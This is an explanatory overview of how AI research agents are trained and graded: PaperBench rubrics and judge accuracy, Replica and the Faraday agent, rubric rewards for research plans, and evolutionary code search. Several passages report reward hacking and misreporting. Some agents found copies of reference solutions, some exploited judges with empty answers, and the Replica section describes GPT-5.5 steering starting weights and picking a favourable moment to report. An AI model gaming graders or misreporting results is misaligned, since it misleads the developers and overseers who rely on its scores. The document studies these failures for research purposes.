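A PaperBench rubric is a tree with the whole replication at the top. Starace and colleagues divided the replication into smaller and smaller requirements until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails only these smallest requirements, the leaves. The scores above them are averages weighted by each requirement's importance, not its difficulty.

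Each leaf is one of three types. A *code development* leaf passes if the submitted code appears to implement something correctly. An *execution* leaf passes if a particular step ran when the benchmark software executed the agent's script. A *result match* leaf passes if the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method makes classifiers more accurate than an older one. An agent writes code for the new method and for the comparison, but gets the older method wrong, so the comparison never runs. A small rubric might grade the attempt like this:

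| Part of the work (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Type | Grade | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods (2) | New method coded (3) | Code development | 1 | 30% |
| Methods (2) | Older method coded (1) | Code development | 0 | 10% |
| Comparison (3) | Comparison coded (1) | Code development | 1 | 15% |
| Comparison (3) | Both methods trained and accuracies recorded (1) | Execution | 0 | 15% |
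| Comparison (3) | New method more accurate (2) | Result match | 0 | 30% |

The methods score (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.75, and the comparison scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25. The whole attempt scores (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 5 = 0.45.

An attempt that also coded the older method and ran the comparison, but got the wrong result, would score 0.70. If only results counted, both attempts would score 0, and the difference between them would have no effect on GRPO training. Starace and colleagues included the other two types of leaf so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

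The example also shows the weakness of PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version in which the judge grades only the code development leaves. If the other leaves were removed and the weights kept the same, the first attempt would score (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.90, even though its comparison has never run.

### How accurate is the judge?

PaperBench's judge is a language model that grades one leaf of the rubric at a time. It receives the paper, the leaf's requirement and the relevant files from the submission. If the submission is too long, the model ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ones.

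To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the results. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the F1 score was 0.83. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's passes that are correct, with recall, the share of the true passes that the judge finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If people pass 100 leaves, and the judge passes 83 of those and 17 others that should have failed, precision and recall are both 83% and F1 is 0.83. Random grading scored 0.49. The judge's overall accuracy was also 83%, so it got about one leaf in six wrong.

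Many of these errors would do little harm in training. A rubric has hundreds of leaves, so random mistakes partly cancel out. If the judge wrongly passes the same leaf in every attempt, the mistake cancels too, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. Errors matter when they favour one kind of attempt, such as code that looks thorough but is wrong.

The judge was least accurate on code development leaves, where it has to decide whether code is correct by reading it. Its F1 there was 0.72, compared with 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.94 on result match leaves. At launch, agents earned nearly all their points from code development. OpenAI's o1, with the scaffold that suited it best, scored 43.3% on code development, 4.5% on execution and 0.0% on result match. A developer training such a model would have relied mostly on the judge's least reliable grades. Current agents get much more of their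 code to run, so this is probably less of a problem now.

### Why PaperBench was hard to train on

Grading one submission with o3-mini cost about $66 at March 2025 prices. The larger o1 model cost about $830 per submission and reached an F1 of 0.84. Starace and colleagues put the cost of a human expert at $1,200 for 12 hours' work.

Training multiplies the cost of grading. Suppose one training step uses ten papers and eight attempts at each. Grading the 80 attempts costs 80 × $66 = $5,280, and 600 such steps cost about $3.2 million, not counting the cost of the attempts. With Code-Dev, at about $10 per submission, a step costs $800. Starace and colleagues also tried merging the lower levels of the tree, so that the judge gave one score to a group of leaves. On one submission this cut the cost tenfold with little loss of accuracy, but the grades were unsatisfactory in other cases. Prices for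 a given level of model ability have fallen since, so cost is probably less of an obstacle now.

The number of papers is a bigger problem. With only 20, the model would attempt each one 2,400 times in those 600 steps.

Writing more rubrics the same way would have been slow. Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several rounds. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. At 50 hours per rubric, 240 rubrics would take one person about six years. Starace and colleagues also tried having language models write the rubrics, but the models of early 2025 could not do so reliably.

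The experiments can also be hard to run. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) used PaperBench's papers to test a new format for publishing research. It left eight of them out of its reproduction experiment because they needed special infrastructure or more computing than the budget allowed.

No published project appears to have trained a model on PaperBench's own rubrics or on Code-Dev, though an AI company could have done so privately. Published work uses them as tests. *Enhancing Automated Paper Reproduction via Prompt-Free Collaborative Agents* (2025) and *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) both describe systems that write code from papers, and both report scores on Code-Dev. The second system extracts hundreds of yes-or-no criteria from a paper and revises its code to meet them. These criteria serve as its own rubric for improving a single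 piece of work, while PaperBench's rubric remains the final test.

### Replica: tasks and rubrics made by models

By 2026, language models could write usable rubrics. Falck, Sabri and colleagues used them to build Replica, a collection of 310 replication tasks from 100 papers (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026).

In each task, the agent must run a paper's experiment to recreate one results figure that has been removed from the paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the figures and captions, and software erased the chosen figure. Falck and colleagues then checked every task by hand and dropped the bad ones. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as weather forecasting and chemistry.

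The agent has one hour and a seventh of an H200 GPU. Many of the original experiments were far larger, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the paper's claim. This keeps the compute for each task low and gives the agent practice at deciding how to scale down an experiment, which Kaggle competitions rarely require.

Claude Opus 4.7 writes each task's rubric from the paper without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric focuses on the scientific claim rather than on details such as axis ranges. The rubrics cover how closely the new figure resembles the original, whether it supports the paper's claim, whether the agent ran the experiment the paper describes, how well the agent used its time and computing, and whether the agent was honest.

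One task comes from a paper on boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers. The missing figure should show ten U-shaped curves, one for each input. The rubric's score for supporting the claim is 1.0 if all ten curves are clearly symmetrical and similar, 0.5 if the U shape is faint or appears in only some panels, and 0 if the curves are flat or very different from each other and the agent doesn't acknowledge the problem.

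The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It has ten minutes to examine the agent's files, the record of the agent's work and the original figure, and it can rerun the code. It scores each of the five parts from 0 to 1, and the average is the reward. This rubric is much coarser than PaperBench's, which has hundreds of leaves. Starace and colleagues expected more reliable judges to need less detailed rubrics.

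### Noisy scores and credit by turn

An AI judge may score the same attempt differently each time, and GRPO can amplify this noise. If the judge gives eight equally good attempts slightly different scores, GRPO divides the differences by the scores' standard deviation, so the resulting updates can be as large as if the attempts really differed in quality.

Falck and colleagues therefore have the judge score each attempt three times and use the average. If the errors are independent, this cuts the noise variance to a third. The rubrics also make the judge more consistent. A judge with the same general instructions for every task needed eight scores per attempt to become as consistent as the rubric judge was with three.

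Ordinary GRPO also treats every token in an attempt alike, which is imprecise when the attempt is an hour of research. In Replica, the judge also assigns a weight to each turn, or step the agent takes. The training program scales these weights so that they average 1 over all the tokens.

Suppose an attempt has three turns of 200, 300 and 500 tokens. The judge rates the first turn, in which the agent chose the experiment, as four times as important per token as the others. The weights then add up to 4 × 200 + 1 × 300 + 1 × 500 = 1,600 across all tokens. To make them add up to 1,000, the number of tokens, the program multiplies each weight by 1,000 ÷ 1,600, which gives 2.5, 0.625 and 0.625. If the attempt's advantage is 0.8, tokens in the first turn get 2.0 and the rest get 0.5. If the advantage were negative, the same weights would discourage the first turn most, so the weights have to reflect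 how much each turn affected the outcome, for better or worse.

When Falck and colleagues removed these weights late in training, the average reward collapsed after about 50 steps. But they had introduced both the weights and the repeated scoring only at step 491 of 659. Before that, the judge scored each attempt once and every turn received equal credit, so training can proceed for hundreds of steps without either.

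Each step used eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The time limit per attempt was 30 minutes for most of the run and an hour after that. If every attempt used its full time, the experiments took about 5,300 hours on whole H200 GPUs. A single GRPO pass over MLE-bench would take nearly three times as many hours, though on much slower GPUs.

### Faraday's results

The trained agent, Faraday, is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It plans the research and checks the results, but is instructed not to write code. It delegates coding to GPT-5.5 in Codex, as a researcher might use a coding assistant. For most of the training, it used the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini instead.

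On the 68 test tasks, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. It beat both on 60% of the tasks, whereas three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time. It beat both on 73% of the training tasks, but this is weaker evidence because Faraday had already gone through those tasks about 27 times, attempting each one eight times per pass.

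Faraday uses GPT-5.5 as a tool, so the comparison is between GPT-5.5 working alone and GPT-5.5 working under a trained supervisor. It doesn't show that a small model can do better research on its own than a large one. The supervisor's training evidently matters, because the original Qwen model had the same tool and scored lowest of all the agents.

A more serious problem is that GPT-5.5 was also the judge. Faraday had trained for 659 steps against this judge, and its rivals had not. To see whether better instructions would close the gap, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times using the judge's feedback. The final prompt described the judge's criteria, but GPT-5.5 scored barely higher with it. So knowing the criteria doesn't fully explain Faraday's lead, though training can pick up preferences too subtle for a prompt to describe.

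The records of individual attempts suggest that Faraday learned some real research habits. When training failed in a task that required a small network to learn to produce a regular signal, the coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5 on its own chose starting weights that steered the network towards the answer, then picked a favourable moment to report. In the best Claude attempt at a task based on Minecraft, Claude supplied a ready-made library of skills, although the experiment was meant to test whether an agent could learn them. Falck and colleagues chose these examples from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so they are not typical.

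Two small tests went beyond the original tasks. One used eight full-size replications, with up to eight hours and eight large GPUs. Faraday beat Claude on five of them, with one run each. The other used 20 tasks with a changed dataset or an altered claim, and the judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19. Falck and colleagues had not checked the judge against people on either kind of task.

### Does the judge agree with experts?

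Falck and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students and graduates to rank six attempts at the same task without knowing which model had made each one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated rankings average 0, and reversed rankings score −1.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
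|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, scored twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| General judge, scored twice | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and an expert | 0.19 | about 60% |
| General judge and an expert | 0.15 | about 58% |

(The percentages follow from tau if there are no ties.) The experts often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any judge could do. But a judge that learned exactly what the experts have in common would agree with each of them more than they agree with one another, because its ranking would not be noisy. The rubric judge's agreement with the experts, at 0.19, is well below that level.

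The study does not clearly show that rubrics bring the judge closer to experts. Where the two judges disagreed, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Rubrics clearly make the judge more consistent, but that doesn't make its judgments correct. The study used ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed strongly, so agreement with experts is probably higher on ordinary tasks.

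Even a tau of 0.19 can be enough to learn from. As with predicted experiment results, more attempts can make up for random errors, but not for a bias the judge repeats every time.

A second study tested whether experts agreed with the judge when it scored Faraday's attempt at least 0.2 higher than both rivals' attempts. Eleven people ranked sets of three attempts, one each by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings, or 71%, compared with the third expected by chance. Because the study included only these large leads, it shows that experts usually agree with the judge about them, but not that experts would prefer Faraday on average, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. Only the judge's scores therefore support the 6% and 8% leads.

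Falck and colleagues estimate that Replica could gain 36,000 tasks a year from the papers accepted at three leading conferences. At that scale, some of the published results would be wrong, and an agent that honestly failed to reproduce one might lose marks for it. The team has mostly avoided this problem so far by choosing well-known papers.

### Rewards for research plans

Replica still needs up to an hour of experiments per attempt. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) avoids experiments. The model receives a research goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words, which a judge grades.

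The goals and rubrics come from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, reads a paper and picks out up to three new ideas. For each idea, it writes a research goal describing the problem the researchers faced before they had the idea. It also writes 15 criteria for a good plan, along with a reference solution based on what the researchers did. Claude Sonnet 4 then cuts the criteria to ten and chooses the best candidate from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine learning papers, without any human writing.

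One goal is to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. The rubric requires the plan to be fully automatic, which the goal already states. It also requires a way to decide when to stop revising the instructions, which the model has to work out for itself.

The judge is a copy of the original model that stays unchanged during training. A model can learn from a judge no better than itself because the judge has the rubric and the reference solution, and checking a plan against an answer key is easier than writing one. A criterion counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format. A plan that meets seven of ten criteria earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it exceeds the length limit.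 Without the length limit, plans grew much longer during training.

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the original and trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, which took 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. The average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan, which is good evidence that models can write sensible rubrics from papers.

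Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 77% of the time for meeting the goal's requirements and 73% for soundness, but only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility. The plans had become more thorough but also more complicated.

The judge seems to have caused this. During training, it scored the plans as more and more economical, while Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues used as an independent check, rated them as less so. After about 120 steps, the judge's overall scores kept rising but Claude's didn't rise to match, and the plans began to fill up with unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. Developers can use a stronger judge in this way to decide when to stop training, but a developer training the most capable model wouldn't have one and would need human experts instead.

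Even strong judges agreed only moderately with the experts. The combined vote of three leading models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 with the experts' majority view, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. As with Replica, single judgements are unreliable, but the average over many attempts is still informative.

In tests on a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, training worked best with both the rubrics for individual goals and the general guidelines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's plans met 12.0% of the criteria before training and 29.7% after training with the full method. The figure after training was 20.9% without the rubrics for individual goals and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions instead lowered the figure to 3.4%, because the model copied their style but started to ignore the goal's requirements.

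The skill also carried over between fields. A model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals, according to the jury of three models. It can't have learned much about machine learning from medical papers, so it probably picked up general habits, such as covering every requirement and planning proper checks. Goel and colleagues think their training mainly brings out abilities the model already has.

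Automatically written rubrics can still give away points. In the example about tool instructions, the first half of the criteria restate requirements from the goal, so a plan can earn some credit by promising to meet them. *PaperGym* (2026), a collection of 20,000 similar tasks, tries to prevent this by writing the question only from a paper's goal and background, and the reference solution from its method and experiments. It reports that 3.7% of criteria still leak, and that this is the lowest rate among open collections. In training, PaperGym first uses a copy of the model that can see the rubric as a teacher, then uses the rubric to supply the reward for GRPO.

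Nobody carried out the plans in Goel and colleagues' study. In 73% of cases, the experts expected the trained model's plans to lead to better results, but a plan can look sound and still fail for reasons that only an experiment would reveal. Training this way gives the model no feedback on which of its ideas work.

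## How do automatically scored research tasks drive evolutionary code search?

Evolutionary code search repeatedly changes programs and builds on the better ones. It runs every idea, which avoids the problem of an AI judge giving a high score to a research plan that fails when someone tries it. A developer can therefore use a research task with a good scoring method to look for better training methods directly, without first training a better research agent.

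### The algorithm

The language model only writes new candidates. As *PathWise* (2026) explains, ordinary software outside the model does the scoring and decides what to keep. A basic search works like this:

1. Store the starting program and its score.
2. Choose one or more stored programs as parents, usually favouring those with good scores.
3. Show the model the parents and their results, and ask for an improved version.
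4. Run the new program.
5. Score the result.
6. Store the program if it is worth building on, discard it if not, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the starting program takes 200 seconds to train a small language model to a target loss. A short search might go like this:

| Program | Parents | Change | Time to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | 200 s |
| A | Start | Smaller batches of text | 190 s |
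| B | Start | New optimizer that needs fewer but slower steps | 206 s |
| C | Start | Wider network | Never reaches it |
| D | B | Faster GPU code for the new optimizer | 175 s |
| E | A and D | Both sets of changes | 166 s |

The simplest kind of search, greedy search, keeps a new program only if it beats the current best. It would have discarded B and would have found D only if the model had proposed the optimizer and the faster GPU code together. A search that stores a varied population can keep B despite its worse score, but it also uses runs on programs that never lead to an improvement.

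### Why a continuous score needs no conversion

A *fitness function* is the score that evolutionary search uses to choose which programs to build on. If the search chooses parents by rank, the score only has to put the programs in the right order. RE-Bench's GPU task uses the logarithm of the runtime, but the runtime itself would give the same ranking. Scores from different tasks don't need a common scale either, because each search works on one task.

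A continuous score also shows small improvements. In the example, A and C would get the same result under a pass mark of 180 seconds. Kaggle medals also miss improvements that don't cross a threshold. On most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can see a continuous score while it works, so a search program can use the task without changing it. PaperBench's rubric gives partial credit too, but grading 700 attempts in a search would cost about $46,000 at the original price.

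The nanoGPT speedrun scores a program by the time it takes to train the model to the target loss of 3.28. This is a drawback for search because a program that just misses the target gets no score. Some projects therefore fix the training time and score the final loss, which gives partial credit and makes every run take equally long.

### From FunSearch to autoresearch

Google DeepMind used this method in FunSearch (2023) to evolve short functions for mathematical problems, and extended it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) to larger programs and practical computing problems. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps its population of programs varied. AlphaEvolve divides the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, and within each island it keeps the best program of each of several kinds, so that one early success doesn't displace all the other programs.

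OpenEvolve is an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve's published design, and ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve belong to the same family.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released a much simpler version, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). Its repository has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The second trains a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains the human's instructions. Each experiment trains for five minutes, and the score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, where lower is better. The agent keeps a change if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. One GPU can run about 100 experiments overnight.

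*AutoScientists* (2026), which runs teams of agents on this task, reports such a chain. The starting script scored 0.99476. One agent halved the batch size, which allowed about twice as many training steps in the same time, and the score fell to 0.98573. Two more accepted changes lowered it to 0.98106. The second of these removed one of five repeated calculations in the optimizer and improved the score by only 0.00108.

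Karpathy also ran the loop for about two days on nanochat, a small open language-model project. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. These worked in combination and also helped a model with twice as many layers. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Later, *GEAR* (2026) added populations to the loop, and *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) used the loop to improve software that splits transcripts of Quran recitation into verses.

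### Results on machine learning tasks

More elaborate searches don't always do better. Zou and colleagues gave six research agents the same model, GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments on each of 18 machine learning tasks. They scored each agent by its improvement over the starting program on hidden test data, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible scores. The best agent, a complicated tree search, averaged 0.193, compared with 0.192 for Autoresearch and 0.151 for OpenEvolve.

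The averages hide large differences between tasks. On a privacy task, autoresearch scored 0.575 and OpenEvolve 0.032, but on a task about learning from unlabelled images, autoresearch scored 0.003 and OpenEvolve 0.093. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small changes help, and stalls when most don't. They built an agent that starts with greedy search and branches out once it stops improving. Its average of 0.208 supports their explanation, but the lead is small, and they tested the agent on the same 18 tasks they drew the explanation from.

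The speedrun lets researchers compare agents with years of human effort. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next, and they struggled even with hints. Agents have improved quickly since. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Code and Codex worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that is scored by the number of training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. The agents used about 14,000 GPU hours on about 10,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

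The human record has since fallen to 2,600 steps. In a later test, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 41% of the gap between the baseline and the human record after one day, and 82% after 8.7 days and 811 experiments, when it reached 2,726 steps. These agents chose what to try next without a fixed rule for selecting parents, but the score played the same role.

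Published searches on RE-Bench's own tasks are hard to find. *The Last Human-Written Paper* describes a close example on nanogpt_chat_rl, which appears to be RE-Bench's chatbot task. An agent with detailed records of earlier research settled into a loop of running a step, scoring it, keeping the best result and restarting from there. It was still making useful variations when time ran out. An agent with only an ordinary paper tried more radical changes, ran out of ideas and repeatedly tried to stop early. This single case is weak evidence of how far a full evolutionary search would get on RE-Bench.

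### Search and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of search with training. It uses two tasks that resemble work at an AI company. The pre-training task starts from a version of the speedrun code, and the aim is to train a 124-million-parameter language model faster. The post-training task starts from a GRPO program that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, and the aim is higher accuracy in a fixed time.

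One model proposes an idea in plain language. A coding model then writes ten versions of the code change in parallel, with up to two rounds of repairs for any that don't fit the existing code. The system runs the first version that fits and returns its score. For the pre-training task, that score is 1 divided by the loss after 25 minutes of training. Si and colleagues measured the time to reach a loss of 3.28 only for the best program.

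The search began with 50 ideas for post-training or 80 for pre-training. Each later round mixed two kinds of new idea. Some were variants that combined the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to differ from a random sample of earlier ideas. The split was even at first, and the share of variants then gradually grew. Ten rounds produced these results:

| | Post-training accuracy | Pre-training time |
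|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best program from search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human program | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

In post-training, the search matched the result of a good student in a Stanford course, but in pre-training it fell far short of the specialists in the public speedrun, who had been improving the code for more than a year.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best post-training program in the second round by removing GRPO's limit on update size and a related correction, then tuning the settings. Claude Opus 4.5 found the best pre-training program in the ninth round by changing the network and averaging the model's weights over the course of training. Opus kept improving with more rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

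Si and colleagues also compared the search with simply asking GPT-5 for more ideas. With 240 ideas each on the pre-training task, the search did clearly better. But the search used more tokens per idea, because some of its prompts include as many earlier ideas as will fit. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined records of other searches and found that independent attempts often do as well with far fewer tokens. The extra tokens matter less when each idea needs an expensive training run, because the GPUs may then cost more than the tokens.

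For the reinforcement learning test, Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO to propose better ideas, using the same scores as rewards. Ideas that failed to run received a reward of 0. Each update used either 256 post-training ideas or 128 pre-training ideas. Each pre-training idea needed eight GPUs, so running all 128 at once required 1,024 GPUs.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 on pre-training. The best reward in each group fluctuated without a clear trend. The model had learned to propose ideas that were likely to run. Two simple changes, averaging the model's weights during training and swapping one standard network component for another, made up 51 of its 128 pre-training ideas at the start and 119 by the end. The model also reasoned less before answering, probably because longer reasoning tended to produce complicated ideas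 that failed more often.

The GRPO formula helps explain this. The baseline's loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.307, and the best loss the search found, 3.141, gives 0.318. If half the ideas in a large group fail and the rest only match the baseline, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both about 0.154. A failure then gets an advantage of −1, an idea that matches the baseline gets 1, and an idea as good as the search's best would get about 1.07. Avoiding failure therefore raises the advantage by 2, while improving from the baseline to the search's best adds only about 0.07. Training therefore favours safe ideas, and the average rises while the variety needed to find something exceptional disappears. In a search, a failed idea wastes computing time but doesn't push the model toward safer ideas, and the search keeps a rare success and can build on it.

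This does not show that search is generally better than reinforcement learning. The searches used Claude and GPT-5, which were much stronger than the Qwen model, and the reinforcement learning used a single prompt for each task, which makes the model more likely to settle on a narrow set of answers. Si and colleagues briefly tried showing the model earlier ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear early gains. A reward that favours the best attempt, such as the one in Frontis-MA1, might work better.

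### What the developer gets

Reinforcement learning produces a changed model while code search produces a program, so the dangerous tasks differ between them. Training on Kaggle competitions matters only if the model's skills transfer to other tasks, but a program that trains language models faster is useful immediately, even if the model that wrote it has learned nothing.

The speedrun has already produced one such advance. Muon, an optimizer that people developed for the contest, is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. As of April 2026, the official history credited four speedrun records to AI agents, each working with a human partner, but these were more modest improvements. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Zitong Yang, 2026) argues that such searches can cover more possible training methods than researchers could explore by hand.

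The model itself improves only if someone trains it on the search results. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) presents EvoTune, which alternates between searching for programs and training the model on their scores. On the problem of packing items into as few bins as possible, a Llama model scored 3.13 on test problems with EvoTune and 3.45 with FunSearch at the largest search budget (lower is better). *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) also uses search to produce training data.

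### Overfitting to the score

A search that keeps the best of many results will sometimes keep a lucky one. Suppose 100 changes have no real effect, but random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 0.001. The best of the 100 will look about 0.0025 better than it is, which is more than twice the gain from the optimizer change in AutoScientists. The agents in AutoScientists began by rerunning the baseline to estimate this noise. Repeating promising runs or testing them on fresh data catches many of the lucky results.

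An improvement can also be real but work only under limited conditions. For example, settings that are ideal for five minutes of training may be poor for five weeks. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas worked on larger models or other datasets. To try to prevent this problem, the nanochat leaderboard requires changes to work for models of different depths, according to a guide hosted by Mintlify.

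A recent speedrun record illustrates the difficulty. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a larger percentage reduction than all the other records since January 2025 combined. The new program builds a table of which tokens usually follow particular phrases in the training data and gives these tokens to the model as hints. The idea is clever and meets the contest's target, but part of the lower loss comes from looking up phrases in the table, so it may not speed up the training of large models nearly as much.

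*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses overfitting with DiscoGen, a program that generates research tasks with separate test conditions. In one example, an agent writes a loss function and a network for a reinforcement learning system. It can experiment on two environments, a simulated four-legged robot and the Atari game Freeway. DiscoGen then tests the finished method on two others, a robot arm that pushes objects and the survival game Craftax. It creates the test code only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't tune its method to the test.

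DiscoGen varies the field of research, the datasets, the parts of the program the agent must write, and whether it starts from working code or an empty file. For a field with m replaceable parts, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code, the number of tasks is

2 × 3 × b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The 2 is the number of starting points, and the 3 is the number of goals (performance, speed or energy use). The first bracket is the number of ways to choose at least one part. The second is the number of ways to assign each dataset to practice, testing or neither, with at least one for practice and one for testing. Language modelling has three parts, four datasets and two versions, which gives 12 × 7 × 50 = 4,200 tasks. The total over all 14 fields is about 99 billion, but 98% of these are in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and many tasks differ only slightly.

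Goldie and colleagues used the generator to improve an agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the prompt of an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 over 30 rounds, using between one and 30 different tasks. They then rated the resulting agents on new tasks with Elo scores, which come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess:

| Tasks used to improve the prompt | Practice datasets | Hidden datasets | Hidden datasets, new fields |
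|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1,063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,047 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

More variety led to better results on the hidden datasets, although the differences in new fields were small compared with the margins of error. The practice scores showed no such pattern, and a developer who looked only at them would have chosen the prompt based on five tasks.

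Hidden tests make it harder for a search to succeed by luck or narrow tuning, and the tasks remain just as useful for building research agents. Goldie and colleagues designed DiscoGen partly so that developers could train agents on its tasks. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, which is one of the main obstacles to training on it. DiscoGen avoids this obstacle because it can keep generating new tasks.

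## What do agents learn when the grader can be fooled?

Hidden tests catch programs that did well by luck, but an agent can also get a high score by fooling the grader. On a benchmark, this often does little damage. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, used AI reviewers to read all 2,912 runs by 14 models and checked their findings by hand. It counted 38 attempts to cheat, or 1.3%. Only eight of these earned any credit, and setting their scores to zero lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

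A grader that can be fooled does more harm in training, because training reinforces whatever earned the score. In an early run of *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains a model on several kinds of agent task at once, agents found copies of the reference solutions on their own machines. On one set of software tasks, they used these copies in 12% of all attempts but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward.

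### How training finds a flaw

A training run makes thousands of attempts, so it also works as a search for the grader's mistakes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which mistakes it finds. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a single bracket. For each trick of this kind, Lyu and colleagues calculated

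exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts that use the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

Suppose each training step has 256 attempts. A trick that the model tries 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step. A trick that the model tries 4% of the time and the judge accepts 50% of the time earns about 5.1, so the model should learn it first. Cheating became established in 12 of the main runs, and each time it began with the trick that had the highest exposure, meaning the most expected rewards per step. That trick also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of the 12 runs.

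A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether models will learn to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two particular empty answers on more than 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this weakness because they contain few such answers.

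The experiment was artificial in that Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to use these tricks occasionally, because the original model almost never tried them (19 times in 174,760 answers). A stronger model that reasons about how its work will be scored may use them without this fine-tuning.

Cheating took hold only on hard problems. On these, a trick is often the only success in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of about 2.65, compared with about 0.58 if five honest attempts also succeed. Many research tasks are hard enough that a trick will often be the only success.

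### Cheating on research tasks

An agent can sometimes read the hidden answers, as in the four MLE-bench competitions with leaked labels. In some tasks, the score depends on files the agent controls, such as a log where its own program reports the result. An agent can also copy a published solution when the task was meant to test whether it could produce one itself.

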